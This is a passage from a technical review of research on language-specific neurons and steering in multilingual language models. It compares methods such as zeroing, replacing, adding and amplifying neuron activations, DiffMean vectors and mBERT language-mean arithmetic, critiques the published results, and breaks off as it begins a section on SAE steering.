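*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) got less consistent results by switching off a different set of neurons, the top 1,000 that, on its account, carry the model's internal representation over to the output language. The models often produced broken or repetitive text, but sometimes they gave a sensible answer in another language, such as English for an Italian question or Chinese for a Japanese one. The paper describes these pairs as linguistically close, which is doubtful for Japanese and Chinese, since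 they share many characters but are unrelated.

### Is zero the same as off?

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue that setting a neuron to zero does not really deactivate it. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages while changing the neurons of the test language. The tasks were XNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, answering a question with an exact extract from a given text. Zeroing raised perplexity significantly, but they report that it did not hurt task performance as much as setting each neuron to its 10th percentile, a value it exceeds 90% of the time.

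Their own numbers support this only in part. With LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1, zeroing cost at most 1.5 points of accuracy on XNLI, but it did real damage on XQuAD. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Language | No change | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 10 |
| Hindi | 38 | 23 | 37 |
| Chinese | 56 | 33 | 33 |

Overwriting the selected neurons with the 10th percentile is clearly worse than zeroing them only for Vietnamese, and for Hindi zeroing is much worse. The damage depends on where a neuron's normal values lie.

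The general point still holds, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives a better example. On English text, the English neurons it selects in Llama-3.1-8B average within about half a standard deviation of zero, so zeroing them changes almost nothing. Their averages on other languages are about 1.5 standard deviations from their English averages, which is why overwriting them with the other languages' averages does so much harm. Someone who only zeroed these neurons could easily conclude that the model does not need them for English.

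### Correcting answers in the wrong language

LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues suspected that the neurons of the question's language were not active enough, so they raised those neurons' activations to their average on text in that language. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, and the equivalent share for Vietnamese rose from 60% to 97%. The other four languages started between 73% and 87% and ended between 90% and 100%.

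This is the easiest version of the task, because the question already calls for the right language and the intervention only has to make that language somewhat more likely. The paper also doesn't compare the intervention with telling the model which language to use. For the harder case, a Spanish question with a Chinese answer, it gives one example and no success rate.

Tang and colleagues also report a remarkable improvement in quality, but the ratings changed little. They rose from 3.51 to 4.02 in Spanish and by 0.05 to 0.27 in four other languages, and fell from 3.70 to 3.57 in Vietnamese. Random neurons had caused changes of up to 0.26. For Indonesian, the answers had a rating of 4.16 when only 40% of them were in Indonesian, and 4.28 when nearly all were. Either GPT-4 penalized answers in the wrong language only slightly, or the steered answers were worse in other ways that offset the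 gain.

### Overwriting from an empty prompt

Kojima and colleagues wanted to see whether the neurons could set the language by themselves, so they gave the models no text at all, only the marker that opens a document. For each target language, they overwrote the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. The fixed value was a median: they averaged each neuron over the tokens of each of 500 texts in the language, and took the middle one of the 500 averages. Each model then wrote 100 short texts with random sampling, and FastText counted how many were in the target language. The table gives the average percentage over six languages:

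| Model | No change | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| XGLM-1.7B | 9.2 | 59.3 | 14.7 | 69.0 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 8.5 | 67.0 | 11.0 | 71.5 |
| BLOOM-560m | 12.0 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 85.2 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| BLOOM-3b | 12.2 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama-2-7b | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13b | 12.2 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

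Changing both groups gives the best average in every model. In the XGLM models, the top neurons account for most of the effect, while in BLOOM the more important group depends on the language. With BLOOM-1b7, overwriting the top neurons for Chinese produced 1% Chinese texts, and overwriting the bottom neurons produced 89%. For German, overwriting the top neurons produced 60% German texts, overwriting the bottom neurons produced none, and overwriting both produced 86%. A study that looked only for neurons with high values on the target language would therefore have found almost no effect for Chinese in BLOOM-1b7.

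The Llama-2 models respond far less. Including English inflates their averages, since Llama-2-7b writes English 83% of the time even without intervention. Over the other five languages, its average rises from 0.8% to 25%, and that of the larger Llama-2 model only from 1.8% to 7.6%. The training data seem to explain this better than model size does. Llama-2's data were about 90% English, with 0.1% to 0.2% for each of the other five languages, so text it generates without a prompt is very likely to be English or program code. Many of the sample texts were English or code even with the German or French neurons overwritten. Model size may also matter, since 2,000 neurons are about 0.15% of Llama-2-7b and 0.9% of XGLM-564M, but they are only 0.23% of XGLM-2.9B, which still reaches 71.5%.

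The high scores also need caution, because FastText does not check whether a text makes sense. XGLM-564M's Spanish samples include a repeating list of South American countries. BLOOM-1b7 scores 86% on German and 97% on Japanese, although its training data officially contain neither. Kojima and colleagues suggest that some German and Japanese got in by accident. They may be right, but the German samples contain invented words such as "Ersatzalsacudrettallin", so the score does not show that the intervention uncovered a hidden ability to write German.

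### Translation into an unnamed language

A more useful test gave the models an English sentence and the instruction "Translate an English sentence into a target language", without naming the language. Only the neurons could then decide which language it should be. Kojima and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. These are the results for Llama-2-7b on 100 sentences from the FLORES-200 dataset:

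| Neurons overwritten | In target language, before | After | BLEU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 66% | 2.6 | 17.7 |
| Spanish | 4% | 77% | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| Japanese | 0% | 58% | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| French | 1% | 58% | 4.1 | 21.5 |
| Chinese | 1% | 76% | 1.0 | 11.5 |

The published example is a sentence about Machu Picchu. The unmodified model copied the English. Overwriting the German neurons produced a decent German translation, except that the Room of the Three Windows became several rooms. The Chinese translation was looser and used the wrong Chinese name for Machu Picchu.

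Llama-2-7b, which hardly responded to the intervention from an empty prompt, did best here. XGLM-564M, which had earlier averaged 88.3%, reached 38% for German and 3% or less for the other languages, and its BLEU score was zero throughout. It tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German neurons were overwritten. BLOOM-1b7 reached 56% for German but mostly produced unrelated text or repeated the source sentence, and no BLEU score on these sentences went above 2.8. These two small models probably cannot translate well without examples, and changing their language neurons does not give them that ability. Llama-2-7b can translate, and the prompt already indicates that another language should follow, so the neurons only have to determine which one.

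Naming the language in the prompt worked much better. When the instruction asked for German, the unmodified Llama-2-7b answered in German 96% of the time with a BLEU score of 32.8, nearly twice the score from overwriting the German neurons under the vague instruction. The model also usually followed the instruction when the overwritten neurons were for a different language. With German in the prompt, overwriting the Spanish, Japanese, French or Chinese neurons produced the corresponding language in at most 3% of cases.

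In one exception, overwriting the Chinese neurons when the prompt asked for Japanese produced Chinese 96% of the time. Kojima and colleagues point out that Chinese and Japanese share more neurons in this model than other pairs do, as well as many characters, so the prompt may have already activated some of the Chinese neurons. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the output was so consistently Chinese.

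### What a constant removes

A neuron's value on German text changes from token to token. One can split it into an average and a deviation from that average:

$$g_j(t) = \mu_j + \delta_j(t)$$

Suppose that a neuron takes the values 0.2, 2.8, 0.1 and 2.9 on four German tokens, for an average of 1.5. Zeroing sets all four values to 0, which removes both the average and the deviations from it. Replacement sets them all to 1.5, which keeps the average but still removes the deviations. If the neuron was high on nouns and low elsewhere, its gate value no longer reflects that difference. In a gated block, the gate value is now the same for every token, but the neuron's contribution to the residual stream still varies somewhat because the other factor, $u_j(t)$, does.

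Kojima and colleagues' translation test gives an idea of how much this harms translation quality. When the prompt already asked for German, overwriting the German neurons had little room to improve the choice of language, which went from 96% to 99%. But BLEU fell by about a quarter, from 32.8 to 24.4. For Japanese, it fell from 24.3 to 19.7. The neurons had values typical of the right language, so the most likely cause is the missing variation. If the override was also active while the model read the English source sentence, the German values could also have made that sentence harder to process.

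Overwriting more neurons does more damage to the text. In XGLM-564M, overwriting 200 German neurons was enough to make the published samples German, and overwriting 2,000 still gave mostly readable text. With 20,000, about 9% of the model, the texts became repetitions of "für eine" and "gesch". With 200,000, the output was a row of opening brackets. Kojima and colleagues found the same tendency in all their models and languages. Overwriting more neurons at first makes the target language more likely, but eventually makes the text incoherent.

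Mondal and colleagues found that overwriting a language's LAPE neurons with their own averages affected languages unevenly. On XQuAD, Llama 3.1's share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10% in Chinese but rose slightly in Hindi, from 38% to 40%. They conclude that the neurons also carry information the task requires, and that overwriting removes it. This may be right for Llama, since a score that gives partial credit also fell, from 77.5 to 62.8. In Mistral Nemo, however, exactly correct Chinese answers fell from 47% to 24%, while the partial-credit score barely moved, from 74.9 to 74.0. That model still found roughly the right part of the text but mostly failed to reproduce it exactly. Gurgurov and colleagues later added the average to the neuron's current value instead of overwriting it, which preserves its variation across inputs.

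## Language arithmetic: adding and scaling neuron activations

For their additive method, Gurgurov and colleagues first measure $b_i$, the average gate value of each selected neuron on text in its own language. To force a Japanese answer to a German question, they then make two changes at every token $t$:

$$g_i(t) \;\rightarrow\; g_i(t) + b_i \quad \text{for the Japanese neurons}$$

$$g_i(t) \;\rightarrow\; 0 \cdot g_i(t) \quad \text{for the German neurons}$$

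Gurgurov's group calls this language arithmetic, after task arithmetic, a method for editing weights that Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023. Task arithmetic subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a task. Adding the difference to a model gives it the ability to do the task, and subtracting the difference weakens that ability. Klimaszewski and colleagues had already used the name "language arithmetic" in 2024 for combining language adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on one language each. The method from Gurgurov's group does not change any weights.

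The group multiplies only by zero, so the operation is less general than the word "multiplication" suggests. In some experiments they instead set the unwanted neurons to a small negative number, which is not multiplication.

The published rule also does not specify what happens to a neuron that belongs to both languages. This hardly matters for German and Japanese, but Danish shares two thirds of its neurons with Swedish at the 1% setting. When the question is in Swedish and the answer should be in Danish, zeroing first and then adding leaves the shared neurons at their Danish average. Adding first and then zeroing leaves them at zero, so most of the Danish neurons are off.

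### One neuron under four operations

A Japanese neuron might have an average activation of 2.0 on Japanese text, and activations of 0.1 and 0.9 on two tokens of a question.

| Operation | First token | Second token | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Replacement | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Addition | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Scaling by three | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
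| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacement and zeroing remove the difference between the tokens because both assign every token the same value. Addition keeps the difference of 0.8, but it reduces the ratio of the second value to the first from 9 to 1.4 and overshoots the Japanese average by 0.5. Scaling keeps the ratio and triples the difference. It makes negative values more negative, and it cannot activate a neuron whose value is zero. The second limitation is serious for language forcing, because the neurons that need raising are mostly inactive on the question.

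What the neuron writes into the residual stream also depends on the other factor, $u_i$. After an addition, the neuron writes

$$(g_i + b_i)\,u_i = g_i u_i + b_i u_i$$

times its row of the down matrix. The first term is what the neuron would have written anyway, and the second is what it would have written under replacement. Addition is therefore replacement on top of the original output. The extra term is not a constant push in one direction, because it takes its sign and part of its size from $u_i$.

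### The forcing test

Gurgurov's group compared the operations on their language-forcing test, using the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training in following instructions. The six questions ask how someone is, what their name is, what year it is, what their favourite colour is, what the weather is like and where they are from. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language, according to FastText, with different shares of the model's neurons selected:

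| Operation on the target neurons | Source neurons | Top 1% | Top 3% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | unchanged | 30.5 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| Addition | zeroed | 42.3 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| Replacement | unchanged | 23.1 | 31.6 | 32.8 |
| Replacement | zeroed | 35.7 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| DiffMean | unchanged | 28.5 | 35.5 | 37.5 |
| DiffMean | zeroed | 40.5 | 48.0 | 51.2 |

Addition performs best throughout. At the 5% setting, it beats replacement by 12.6 points when the source-language neurons are deactivated and by 10.5 points when they are not. Deactivating these neurons matters about as much, improving addition by 12.1 points, replacement by 10.0 and DiffMean by 13.7. Replacement with deactivation does about as well as addition alone. Deactivation presumably helps because the source-language neurons otherwise keep pulling the answer back towards the language of the question. *CLaS-Bench*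 (2026), a later benchmark of steering methods, also found that activation with deactivation works better than activation alone.

Selecting more neurons also helps, but replacement stops improving at 3% of neurons, while addition gains another 3 points between 3% and 5%. Even the best setting fails on nearly half of the answers.

### Where DiffMean was applied

DiffMean usually means a vector added to the whole residual stream, but in this test Gurgurov and colleagues probably added it only to the selected neurons. They build the vector by subtracting the average activation on the 20 other languages from the average on the target language, but they do not specify in the main text or the appendix where in the model they add it. The result for DiffMean without deactivation rises from 28.5% to 37.5% as the share of selected neurons grows from 1% to 5%. If they had added the vector to the full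 residual stream, the result would not change with the number of selected neurons.

If so, the test compares adding two different constants to the same neurons, either $b_i$ or $b_i$ minus the average on other languages. It does not show that intervening on neurons works better than intervening on the residual stream. In *CLaS-Bench*, where DiffMean does act on the residual stream, DiffMean scored higher than the neuron method.

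### Why addition did better

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that addition works better than replacement because it is less disruptive and preserves the information in the original activations. The example with values of 0.1 and 0.9 overstates this benefit. A typical Japanese neuron is inactive on German text, because the selection method picks neurons with that property. Its gate value there lies between about −0.28, the minimum of Swish, and zero, which leaves little variation to preserve. If the value is −0.1 and the Japanese average is 2.0, addition gives 1.9 and replacement gives 2.0, so the two interventions are almost the same.

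Addition and replacement have different effects once the answer has begun in Japanese. The neuron is now active without intervention, with values around 2.0. Addition raises these values to around 4.0, while replacement holds them at 2.0. Addition therefore preserves the variation at this stage, but it also doubles the neuron's normal activation. Either effect could explain the better result, and the higher activation has nothing to do with addition being less disruptive.

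If the group applied DiffMean to the selected neurons, its results help separate the two explanations. DiffMean preserves as much variation as addition does but scored 4 to 6 points lower at the 5% setting, so preserved variation cannot explain that gap. A smaller change in activation might, because DiffMean adds less than the full average whenever a neuron is also somewhat active on other languages, as many are under a loose cut-off. Overwriting each neuron with twice its target average would test this directly. The formulas in *CLaS-Bench* allow this because they multiply the average by an adjustable strength for both addition and replacement.

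### How much the test can show

The test used only six questions, and they are unusually easy to answer in any language. "I'm well today," for example, is a stock phrase that appears very often in Japanese training text. The test does not show whether the same intervention would work over several paragraphs on an unfamiliar subject.

The questions also allow the content of the answer to change along with its language. When German was forced, the model answered the Russian question "Where are you from?" with "Ich komme aus Deutschland" ("I come from Germany"). When Korean was forced, it answered the French question about its name with a Korean name, Kim Min-su. The neurons may have made the model continue as a German or Korean speaker would, with a matching name and country, which is a broader change than a switch of language. A question with one correct answer, such as the boiling point of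 water, would test whether the content stays the same.

Nobody rated the answers for fluency or relevance, a limitation the group acknowledges. Short answers are also harder for FastText to classify, especially when the languages are closely related. "Jeg kommer fra Norge" ("I come from Norway") is correct in both Danish and Norwegian, so FastText can't reliably label it as one or the other. Some of the recorded failures and successes among the Scandinavian languages may therefore be due to the classifier.

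Success also varied greatly between languages. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easier targets, whereas output was inconsistent for languages that probably have little training data. Having many neurons does not help, since Tibetan and Maltese each have more than twice as many as Japanese at the 5% setting. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the poor control to weaker or less distinct representations, but the model may simply write these languages badly under any circumstances. Comparing forcing success in each language with how well the model answers ordinary questions in that language would separate the two explanations. The forcing test includes neither this baseline nor a run with random neurons.

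### Is there an internal hierarchy of languages?

Gurgurov's group used a stronger intervention than zeroing for the "fallback" experiment, in which they suppressed one language after another on English questions. According to the appendix, setting the neurons to zero did not have the required effects in Llama-3.1-8B, so they set them to −1. In Mistral-Nemo, −2 was not enough, so they used −2.5.

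No input could make the gate produce these values, and they differ from those of a neuron that is off. When $g_i$ is usually positive on English text, setting it to −1 reverses the neuron's usual contribution. The experiment therefore pushes the model away from English, French and the other languages on the list rather than removing its means of producing them. The group also chose the values because they produced the switch. Without a run that sets the same number of random neurons to −1, it is hard to know how much of the behaviour comes from such an unnatural disturbance.

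Gurgurov and colleagues interpret the results as a hierarchy of internal language preferences, but the results don't fit a fixed ranking very well. Spanish, French and Russian had all appeared when only English was suppressed. Under a fixed ranking, suppressing French as well should have left Spanish and Russian in roughly their old positions. Instead, the answers shifted mainly to Russian, with only some in Spanish, Italian and Arabic.

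Shared neurons better explain this step. French and Spanish have many neurons in common, so setting the French neurons to −1 also makes Spanish output less likely. Russian shares fewer neurons with French, so it becomes relatively more likely. On this view, the replacement language depends on which languages the researchers have already suppressed, and a different order of suppression would give a different "hierarchy".

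Shared neurons do not fully explain which languages replace the suppressed ones. After the group suppressed English and four Romance languages, the changed answers were mostly in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, even though German had not yet been suppressed and is one of the easiest languages to force the model into. German shares few neurons with English, if only because English has so few. Perhaps the suppressed neurons also promote the Latin alphabet, in which case suppressing them would make German less likely and the other three languages more likely.

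The order also differs somewhat in Mistral-Nemo. Showing that either model has a ranking of its own would require repeating the experiment with questions in other languages and suppressing the languages in several different orders. The existing results support only the claim that the models can often continue in another language when the first is suppressed.

### Amplifying neurons in six models

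In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) studied how increasing the activations of a language's neurons affects a model's abilities. They tested two models from each of three families. Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters) was trained mainly on Chinese and English, Gemma2 (2 and 9 billion) mainly on English, and SeaLLMs-v3 (1.5 and 7 billion) mainly on Southeast Asian languages.

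The study covers 18 languages: English, Dutch, Indonesian, Malay, Vietnamese, Japanese, Chinese, French, Portuguese, Russian, Estonian, Haitian Creole, Italian, Quechua, Swahili, Tamil, Thai and Turkish. The researchers selected neurons with LAPE at the 1% setting, using about 30,000 words per language from FLORES-200. This is very little text, but the sentences have the same content in every language, so differences in subject matter cannot influence the selection.

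They compare six ways of setting the neurons' activations, which they call steering factors. For the first two, they average each neuron's activation within each sentence in the target language, then overwrite the activation with either the maximum or the median of these averages. For the next two, they take the neuron's highest activation on the test sentence itself and either overwrite the current activation with it or add it. For the last two, which are meant for deactivation, they overwrite the activation with zero or with the 10th percentile.

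In the two-token example, a neuron has values of 0.1 and 0.9, so its sentence maximum is 0.9. Overwriting both values with the maximum gives 0.9 and 0.9, while adding the maximum to each gives 1.0 and 1.8. Neither operation uses information about how the neuron behaves on the target language. Of the six factors, only zero acts as a multiplier, and only trivially, so "amplification" here mostly means overwriting with a high value.

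### The language steering shift

To choose between the factors, the group invented a score, the language steering shift. It uses incomplete factual statements such as "Dublin is the capital city of", along with the correct answer in the language of the statement (the source) and in the target language. The group removed facts whose answers coincide in two languages, like "Jerman", which means Germany in both Indonesian and Malay. For each fact, they compute how much more probable the target answer is than the source answer:

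$$\delta = \log p(\text{target answer}) - \log p(\text{source answer})$$

The language steering shift is the share of facts for which the intervention raises $\delta$. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/185, so each pair of languages seems to have 185 facts. The group ran this test on the three small models, with 15 of the 18 languages.

The following averages are for Indonesian statements and the 14 other languages as targets. (They are a little higher than the published ones, which divide the sum of 14 scores by 15.)

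| Factor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma2-2B | SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with maximum on target language | 95.7 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| Overwrite with median on target language | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| Overwrite with maximum on test sentence | 69.7 | 84.9 | 68.9 |
| Add maximum on test sentence | 67.6 | 83.5 | 65.8 |
| Overwrite with zero | 43.7 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| Overwrite with 10th percentile | 19.3 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

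The two factors based on the target language are clearly best. A statistical test over all source languages found no significant difference between them, and their scores are so close to 100 that any difference must be small.

Adding is slightly worse than overwriting here, the reverse of the result in the forcing test. Gurgurov and colleagues add the neuron's average on the target language, while Rahmanisa and colleagues add its maximum on a sentence in the source language, so the two results don't contradict each other. For Tamil, both factors based on the test sentence score 1.1% in Qwen2.5 and SeaLLMs-v3, compared with 100% for the factors based on Tamil text. The Tamil neurons probably fire so little on an Indonesian sentence that their maximum on it is too low to have any effect. Chinese, one of the two main languages of Qwen2.5, reaches only 48% when the neurons are overwritten with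 the sentence maximum, while French reaches 96%. This fits poorly with the paper's description of the sentence-based factors as working mainly for high-resource languages. How active the target neurons already are on Indonesian text may matter more.

A score near 100% also does not show that the target answer became more probable than the source answer, because any rise in $\delta$ counts as a full success. Suppose the source answer has a log-probability of −1 and the target answer −15, so $\delta$ is −14. If an intervention damages the model and the values fall to −6 and −16, $\delta$ rises to −10. This counts as a success even though the target answer has become less likely. The model never writes text in this test, so the score does not measure how often its output would change language. The paper's conclusion that amplification steers outputs to the target language with over 90% success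 is therefore too strong.

An intervention with random effects would score about 50%, since $\delta$ would rise for half of the facts. When the statements were in Indonesian, overwriting the Malay neurons with their maximum on Malay text scored 48% in Qwen2.5 and 57% in Gemma2, so it had no clear effect on the choice between the two languages in those models. It scored 86% in SeaLLMs-v3. With English statements, it scored 97% to 99% in all three models. The Malay neurons evidently separate Malay from English much better than from Indonesian, which is nearly the same language.

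Zeroing the English neurons of Gemma2-2B, which should make English less likely, also scored 100% with Indonesian statements. One possible reason is that these neurons are slightly negative on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises them. Setting them to the 10th percentile, which lowers them, scored 10%.

The group also tried a less selective list of all neurons that stay active throughout every sentence of a language. With English statements and Qwen2.5, overwriting these neurons with their maximum on the target language scored 30% for Chinese and 11% for Tamil, compared with 99% for both when using the LAPE neurons. Selecting neurons by how much their activity differs between languages therefore helps. The group then amplified the neurons in one layer at a time in Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers. The average score was highest at layer 19 and lowest at layer 10. Layers from 15 onwards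 generally scored well, except the last, and the first few scored better than the middle ones.

### Gains in one language and losses in others

Rahmanisa and colleagues then replaced the neurons' activations with their maximum values on the target language and gave all six models three multiple-choice tests. Include-lite contains questions from school and professional exams, XWinograd involves identifying what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and XCOPA involves choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. "Own" means that the amplified neurons belong to the language of the test, and "other" means that they belong to another language.

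| Model | Include-lite, own | Include-lite, other | XWinograd, own | XWinograd, other | XCOPA, own | XCOPA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | +0.38 | −0.11 | +1.27 | −6.71 | −0.44 | −5.49 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B | +1.02 | +0.54 | −0.76 | −6.83 | −0.18 | −3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.26 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −7.19 | −0.22 | −5.98 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.16 | −0.36 | +0.17 | −3.38 | −0.04 | −1.69 |
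| Gemma2-9B | +0.87 | −0.77 | +0.29 | −5.46 | +0.13 | −2.24 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.25 | −1.03 | +0.15 | −3.38 | +0.07 | −1.43 |

The gains in a model's own language are tiny. Averaged over the six models, scores rise by 0.5 points on Include-lite and 0.2 on XWinograd, and fall by 0.1 on XCOPA. The abstract's emphasis on low-resource languages rests on individual results, such as gains for Quechua, Estonian, Swahili and Tamil on XCOPA, particularly in the SeaLLMs models. Both of these models lost slightly on XCOPA overall, so other languages must have got worse. The paper reports single gains of up to 10%, but with many combinations of model, task and language, a few large gains are likely to appear by chance.

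The losses with another language's neurons are much larger and more consistent on two of the three tests. They average 5.5 points on XWinograd and 3.3 on XCOPA, but only 0.3 on Include-lite. Larger models tend to lose more on XWinograd and XCOPA, perhaps because their accuracy was higher to begin with. Amplifying English neurons also lowered XWinograd accuracy in every model, which the group takes as a hint that these neurons are involved in reasoning. But accuracy could equally have dropped because the intervention pushes the model towards English while it is judging Japanese or Russian sentences.

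These results are evidence against a hope that motivated much of this work, that activating a strong language's neurons might improve a model's performance in a weak one. Mondal and colleagues had already found no such benefit. Gurgurov's group reported gains from adding the averages of related languages, and the amplification study also found gains in some isolated cases. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, amplifying Malay neurons helped translation into Indonesian, and amplifying French or Italian neurons helped translation into Portuguese. But relatedness does not reliably predict a benefit. In Gemma2-9B, amplifying Indonesian neurons did not lower perplexity on Malay, nor did amplifying Malay neurons lower it on Indonesian, whereas amplifying French neurons lowered it on English. Amplifying a language's own neurons modestly lowered perplexity for most languages in that model.

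The translation test had the largest gains. The group asked the models to translate English sentences, with a prompt that either named the target language or only said "the target language". These are some of the BLEU scores, before and after overwriting the neurons of the target language:

| Model and target language | Named, before | Named, after | Unnamed, before | Unnamed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
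| SeaLLMs-v3-7B, French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B, Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Indonesian | 21.3 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish | 23.6 | 28.3 | 0.7 | 26.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, French | 41.9 | 37.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, Swahili | 12.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

When the prompt doesn't name the target language, changing the neurons' activations can determine it, raising the translation score from near zero to a respectable level in Qwen2.5-7B and SeaLLMs-v3-7B. For Indonesian and Turkish in Qwen2.5-7B, the score exceeds that of the unmodified model with a prompt that names the language. Gemma2-9B translates into French better than the other two models, but changing the activations of its French neurons has little effect. A high language steering shift doesn't guarantee good translation. The smaller Gemma2 model scored 100% on that measure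 for French with both Indonesian and English statements, but its French translations reached a BLEU score of only 9.1 when the prompt didn't name the language, compared with 26.5 when it did.

Most of the gain comes from producing output in the right language. When the prompt already named the language, overwriting the neurons lowered the BLEU score in 66 of 96 model-language combinations, by as much as 6 points for Turkish in Gemma2-9B. Most changes were below one point. Some scores are also hard to trust. SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, scored 0.6 on Vietnamese before any intervention, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

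## Steering with language directions and sparse features

Several years before researchers switched language neurons on and off, others did arithmetic on whole representations in multilingual BERT (mBERT), a model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages to fill in hidden words rather than continue a text. They assumed that each vector is the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. If so, one can subtract the language part to remove the language, then add another language's part to replace it. Most methods for steering the residual stream still make this assumption and differ mainly in how they find the language part.

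### Language means in multilingual BERT

The simplest way to estimate the language part of a sentence vector is to average the vectors of sentences in that language. Differences in meaning should cancel out, leaving frequent function words and other constant features of the language. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) proposed subtracting this average from every sentence vector in the language. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) tested how much information about the language is left by training a linear classifier to recognise 73 languages from mBERT's sentence vectors. The classifier was right 96.0% of the time before the subtraction and 85.3% afterwards.

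They concluded that the subtraction largely removes language information, but 85.3% is still very good accuracy for a choice among 73 languages. It is also hard to explain, because if all languages have the same average, a linear classifier trained in the usual way cannot tell them apart. Either the averages did not quite coincide, or the classifier was not strictly linear.

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, exchanged the language part instead of removing it. With averages $\mu$ as the language parts, turning an English word vector $v$ into a French one would read

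$$v' = v - \mu_{\text{English}} + \mu_{\text{French}}$$

and the word whose vector is nearest to $v'$ would be the translation. They tested this kind of exchange on common English words and 11 target languages. The correct translation came first for 10.5% of words and was among the first ten for 46.3%. Without the exchange, the figures were 3.6% and 24.4%. The arithmetic clearly helps, but simply asking mBERT to complete "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is:" gave 44.9% and 70.3%. Gonen and colleagues inferred that mBERT stores most of its translation knowledge in a non-linear way, which addition and subtraction cannot reach.

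### DiffMean in the residual stream

DiffMean applies the same idea to a model that generates text. Let $T$ be the residual-stream vectors at layer $\ell$ on text in the target language, and $O$ those on text in other languages. The steering vector is the difference between their averages, and the intervention adds it at every token with a strength $\alpha$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{h \in T} h - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{h \in O} h, \qquad h_\ell \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

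The DiffMean vector does not depend on the language of the question, so one vector per target language is enough. However, it removes little of the source language. In a study of 21 languages, for example, German makes up only one twentieth of the average that DiffMean subtracts to steer towards Japanese.

The right steering strength depends on the layer. If the residual vector has length 10 and a perpendicular language vector has length 2, a strength of 1 turns the residual vector by 11 degrees and a strength of 10 turns it by 63 degrees. Each block rescales its input, so this angle largely determines what the later layers compute. A small angle may not change the language, and a large one leaves little information about the question.

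When the push is applied in an early layer, many blocks remain to turn it into fluent text, but they can also override it, and a push strong enough to survive may distort the meaning before the model has computed it. A push in a late layer acts almost directly on the next-token scores, with few blocks left to fit the rest of the sentence around it. The same $\alpha$ also produces pushes of different sizes in different layers and models, because their vectors differ in length, so comparing layers at one fixed strength can be misleading.

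Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, compared DiffMean with several other methods on Kojima and colleagues' test of translation into an unnamed language. Their score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by the BLEU score of those outputs. Across three models, twelve languages and three datasets, DiffMean averaged 20.5, higher than every other method except their own. DiffMean also did well in another team's tests, *CLaS-Bench*.

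### A few dimensions of the residual stream

A DiffMean vector usually has a non-zero entry in every dimension. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong and colleagues instead overwrite only 400 dimensions of the residual stream, and they take their success as a sign that a small set of dimensions governs the output language.

Switching the output language by changing only 400 of 4,096 dimensions is weaker evidence than it seems that those dimensions have a special role. Suppose the entries of a language direction follow a bell curve, with no dimension special. The 400 largest entries would still hold about 43% of the vector's squared length, and a vector with only those entries would point roughly the same way as the full one, with a cosine of 0.66. Changing them could therefore switch the language even if the language is spread over all dimensions. A good control would rotate the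 residual stream at random and select the 400 largest entries in the new coordinates. If that worked equally well, the original dimensions would have no special role.

In Wong and colleagues' comparison, Zhong and colleagues' method averaged 6.8 when it used text in one language and 10.3 when it used parallel sentences. These low scores may be weak evidence about the original method, because Wong's group describes normalising and adding vectors for all its baselines, whereas Zhong and colleagues overwrite the selected dimensions. Wong's group also describes the method as sensitive to its settings and to the model.

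### How SAE steering works

SAE features offer another set of directions to choose from. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) sets out the usual procedure in four steps, for a residual vector $h$ at one layer:

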